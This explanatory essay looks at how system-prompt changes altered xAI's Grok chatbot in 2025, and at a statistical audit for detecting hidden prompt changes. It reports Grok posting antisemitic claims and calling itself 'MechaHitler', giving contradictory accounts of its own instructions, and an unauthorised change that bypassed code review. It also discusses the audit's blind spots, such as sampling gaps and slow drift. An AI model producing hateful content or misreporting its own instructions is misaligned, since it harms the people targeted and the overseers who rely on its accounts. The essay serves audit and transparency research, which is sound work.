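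In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said that someone bypassed its usual code review at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time and made an unauthorised change that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI reversed the change. The company also promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, tighten its review process and monitor replies around the clock, but it did not disclose the altered wording.

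Without the instruction's wording, it is hard to say which replies were off-target. The replies about baseball and HBO were off-target if the instruction covered only questions about South Africa, but not if it told Grok to mention South Africa in every reply. Grok's own explanations don't settle this, since it told one user that its creators had instructed it to address the topic but told CNBC that it was not programmed to promote the claim.

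These replies show a change of subject more clearly than a change in endorsement. The baseball reply called the genocide claim "highly debated" and added that South African courts had rejected it. In the same month, Grok also said it was "skeptical" that six million Jews died in the Holocaust. That reply is a better candidate for spillover because it doesn't follow from any claim about South African farmers. But without answers to the same question from before May 14, nobody can tell whether the prompt change caused it.

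### Eleven extra lines in July 2025

The Dutch web page *Groks instructies* reproduces xAI's account of the July episode. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, a software update accidentally added 11 outdated instructions to the prompt. The next day, Grok wrote that people with surnames like Steinberg kept appearing in extreme leftist activism, recommended Adolf Hitler as the person to deal with "anti-white hate", and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI switched Grok off on X at about 3:13 p.m. that day.

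The company then ran ablations, which are tests that remove or change one part at a time, and blamed three lines:

- One told Grok that "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- One read "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response."
- One told it to "reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging" and not repeat information from the post.

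According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put being engaging ahead of its "core values" and to reinforce any leanings already in a thread, including hate speech. The company deleted the added lines, simulated the threads that had triggered the posts, and increased monitoring and checks before release. It also promised to publish the new prompt.

None of the 11 lines mentions Jews or Hitler, so the antisemitic claims were off-target, although the first line does invite offence in general. The other two are style instructions. If xAI is right about them, an instruction about tone changed which claims a public chatbot asserted. This would resemble the speaker account, with Grok taking its views from the posts it was answering. Musk's explanation, quoted by CBS News, is consistent with that account: Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's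 'horrific behavior'* reports that some Nazi references came without any prompting, which fits his explanation less well.

The underlying model probably also matters. The programmer Simon Willison reports Ian Bicking's objection that a small prompt change could not push other companies' models into Nazism. Researchers can test this claim because xAI disclosed all 11 lines of its prompt change.

### What else changed that week

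The 11 lines were only one of several changes.

| Date in July 2025 | Change |
|---|---|
| 4 | Musk announces that xAI has significantly improved Grok |
| 4–6 | xAI adds lines to the published prompt, telling Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims |
| 7, late evening | The update adds the 11 unpublished lines |
| 8 | xAI removes the published line on political incorrectness and switches the bot off |
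| 9 | xAI replaces Grok 3 with Grok 4 |

A comparison of posts from July 3 and July 8 can't separate the effects of the first three changes. Comparing July 8 with July 10 doesn't isolate a cause either, because by July 10 the prompt had lost several lines and the model was new. The requests had changed too, since xAI reported a rise in abusive ones. To isolate the effect of the 11 lines, a tester would have to give one model the same posts with and without those lines. xAI described experiments of roughly this kind but gave no figures, so outsiders can't check how much each line contributed.

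Willison guessed that the two lines in the published prompt were to blame. Fortune (2025) had also linked them to users' complaints that Grok was moving to the right. Two days after Willison's guess, xAI blamed lines that had never appeared in its published prompts. If xAI's account is correct, his guess was wrong, though it was reasonable given what was public at the time.

Screenshots also can't show how common a kind of reply is, because people share the most shocking ones. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that after the May episode, many of the replies were deleted within hours.

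The July posts later affected Grok 4 through its search tool, which is part of its scaffold. When users asked for its surname, Grok searched the web, which brought the "MechaHitler" meme into its context, and gave that as its name. xAI responded by adding an instruction not to trust outside sources about Grok's identity.

Similar cases from 2026 offer less evidence about prompts. OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026) describes a March investigation into hateful posts that Grok wrote in response to users, but does not mention a prompt change. In April, Willison noted that OpenAI's instructions for GPT-5.5 in its coding agent Codex banned talk of goblins, raccoons and pigeons unless clearly relevant. OpenAI presumably added the ban because the model was already bringing them up, in which case the prompt did not cause the off-topic remarks.

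### Old prompts and the same questions

The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes a better comparison, which the New York Times could run once xAI had published its prompts. Reporters used xAI's programming interface (API) to put 41 political questions to Grok under prompts from different dates. Under the May 16 prompt, Grok declined to say which side of American politics had been more violent since 2016. Under the July 6 prompt, it answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents. The July 6 prompt included an instruction to give politically incorrect answers but no information about violence.

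According to a passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), more than half the answers had moved to the right by July 11, mostly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion.

Those counts are weaker evidence of an overall shift than they might seem. A third of 41 is about 14 answers, which leaves between 21 and 27 that moved right. McNemar's formula, applied to the two directions, then gives a result between

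$$\frac{(21-14)^2}{35} = 1.4 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{(27-14)^2}{41} \approx 4.1$$

while the 5% threshold is 3.84. The counts ignore how far each answer moved, though, and the split by subject may be more informative. If the prompts had simply made Grok answer as a conservative, its answers on abortion should have moved right too.

A version of Grok for businesses, without the public bot's prompt, gave more neutral answers to the same questions. This is evidence that the prompts caused much of the slant. But the business version may have had instructions too, because xAI's published files include text that the company adds to API requests.

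### An audit that needs only the answers

Most companies don't make such a comparison possible, so an auditor may have only the chatbot's answers. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, adapt a statistical test that Levin and colleagues developed to detect whether two services use the same system prompt. The adapted audit works as follows:

1. Choose a sensitive topic and write a few open questions about it. Kröger and Barkett had GPT-4o write five for each experiment.
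2. Ask the chatbot each question several times, and repeat this at a later date.
3. Turn every answer into a list of numbers with an embedding model, and average the lists for each date.
4. Calculate the cosine similarity between the two averages.
5. For each question, shuffle the answers between the two dates at random, and recalculate the similarity. Do this many times.

If $s$ is the real similarity and $s^*_1, \dots, s^*_N$ are the similarities after $N$ shuffles, the p-value is

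$$p = \frac{\text{number of shuffles with } s^*_t \le s}{N}$$

If the date makes no difference, grouping the answers by their real dates should look like grouping them by shuffled dates. The audit flags a change if fewer than 5% of the shuffles separate the answers at least as much as the real dates do.

Kröger and Barkett simulated a change in a chatbot by comparing answers under two system prompts, rather than following a live chatbot over time. In some comparisons the prompts were identical, to measure false alarms. In the first experiment, the changed prompt gave the model one of 20 religious outlooks, such as Buddhist or atheist. In the second, it made the model sympathetic to a political controversy or conspiracy theory, such as the claim that the Moon landing was a hoax, and told it not to say so openly. The third compared Grok 4's published prompt with a version rewritten to favour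 a conservative Christian view. They couldn't test the altered prompt from May because xAI had never released it.

| Experiment | Model | Changes detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | GPT-4o mini | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religion | GPT-4o | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Conspiracy | GPT-4o mini | 62 of 62 | 0 of 38 |
| Conspiracy | GPT-4o | 62 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
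| Conspiracy | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Grok's own prompt | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

Overall, the audit detected 444 of 454 changes and raised five false alarms in 196 comparisons. The perfect result for Grok comes from a single rewritten prompt, so it provides little evidence of how the audit would perform on other edits.

The conspiracy experiment comes closest to testing for spillover, because its questions covered subjects such as economic inequality and education and never mentioned the theories. But many of the prompts told the model to let its sympathies influence its answers, so a broad effect was partly intended. The experiment also had no placebo prompt, so the audit might have flagged any extra text, regardless of its content. Levin and colleagues found that even typos in a system prompt can produce a detectable shift.

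A flag therefore shows that the answers differ, but the difference could be in tone or length rather than in what the model endorses. Kröger and Barkett suggest then comparing the answers with political parties' positions, but they expect that this would take too many resources to do often and might miss subtle changes.

### What the audit would miss

Auditors have to choose their topics in advance, and questions about religion might not reveal a new slant on immigration. Auditors could easily have caught the May episode with almost any question, because Grok brought up South Africa under so many subjects. The July episode would have been harder to catch if xAI's explanation is right, because polite questions in a fresh conversation would have given Grok no hostile thread to imitate.

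How often an auditor samples also matters. The July instructions were active for 16 hours, so an auditor sampling once a day at a random time would have had a two-thirds chance of catching them. Sampling once a week would have reduced the chance to about one in ten.

Auditors can also miss slow drift. Suppose a chatbot endorses a higher minimum wage in 60 of 100 runs, and that number rises by one each week until it reaches 75. An auditor who compares each week with the previous one will probably not notice, because each step is smaller than the noise. Comparing every week with the first would reveal the drift, but a single harmless update in tone could then trigger an alarm every week afterward.

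Frequent testing produces false alarms, just as testing many groups of claims does. With a 5% threshold and independent weekly comparisons, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 93%. A stricter threshold reduces this risk but makes small changes harder to detect. Kröger and Barkett acknowledge the problem of repeated tests and leave it for later work.

Audits that compare a chatbot's answers over time also assume that the model stays the same, which is often untrue of a public chatbot. An audit that compared Grok's answers on July 6 and July 10 would have picked up the effects of the switch to Grok 4 even if the prompt had never changed. Scientific American's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* describes a similar overlap, in which Grok's climate answers changed with a new version of the model while xAI was also trying to make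 it politically neutral. Auditors can partly address this problem by putting the same questions to the model through its API. If only the public chatbot's answers change, the cause is more likely to be its prompt or tools, provided that both services run the same model.

### What a published prompt adds

An auditor might find that the car company's chatbot changed its answers on wages between two Tuesdays, but couldn't tell whether the company had asked for that without seeing the prompt. The prompt shows that the new sentence is only about cars, which makes the change on wages off-target. If the underlying model is available through an API, an auditor who has the prompt can also test the sentence's effect directly.

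Outsiders can also date each change to a published prompt. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) describes arranging Anthropic's prompts into a version history to compare them line by line. A tester could take a new instruction from a history like this, such as the one about song lyrics that Willison found in September 2026, and check whether it also makes the model refuse unrelated requests.

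However, a published prompt may be incomplete, as xAI's was in July. *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (Willison, 2025) discusses instructions for Claude's tools that Anthropic left out and that became public only through a leak. API requests can also contain hidden text. When Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API in August 2025, it answered correctly although he hadn't supplied it, so OpenAI must have added the date.

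### Who publishes

Anthropic is the clearest example of a company that publishes its chatbot's prompts, but it doesn't publish all of them. In late November 2026, Anthropic's *System prompts* contained one version of the core prompt for each current model. The company uses that version in some chats with web search turned off, and uses unpublished versions when search is on. Its prompt updates don't apply to the API, so a tester using the API has to add the published text. Willison (2026) notes in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* that Anthropic also doesn't publish the prompts for its agents Cowork and Claude Code.

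xAI's position is less certain. The page that xAI keeps on GitHub listed a public collection of Grok prompts in October 2025, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credited the company with regular releases. But in April 2026, Willison called Anthropic the only major laboratory that published the prompts for its chat systems. It is unclear whether xAI's collection still matches what Grok uses.

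The same 2025 comparison found no published system prompts for the leading models of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. The Future of Life Institute's next assessment, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), singled out Anthropic for publishing both its prompts and its rules for model behaviour. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that includes its system prompt. The office could then compare prompts that outside auditors never see.
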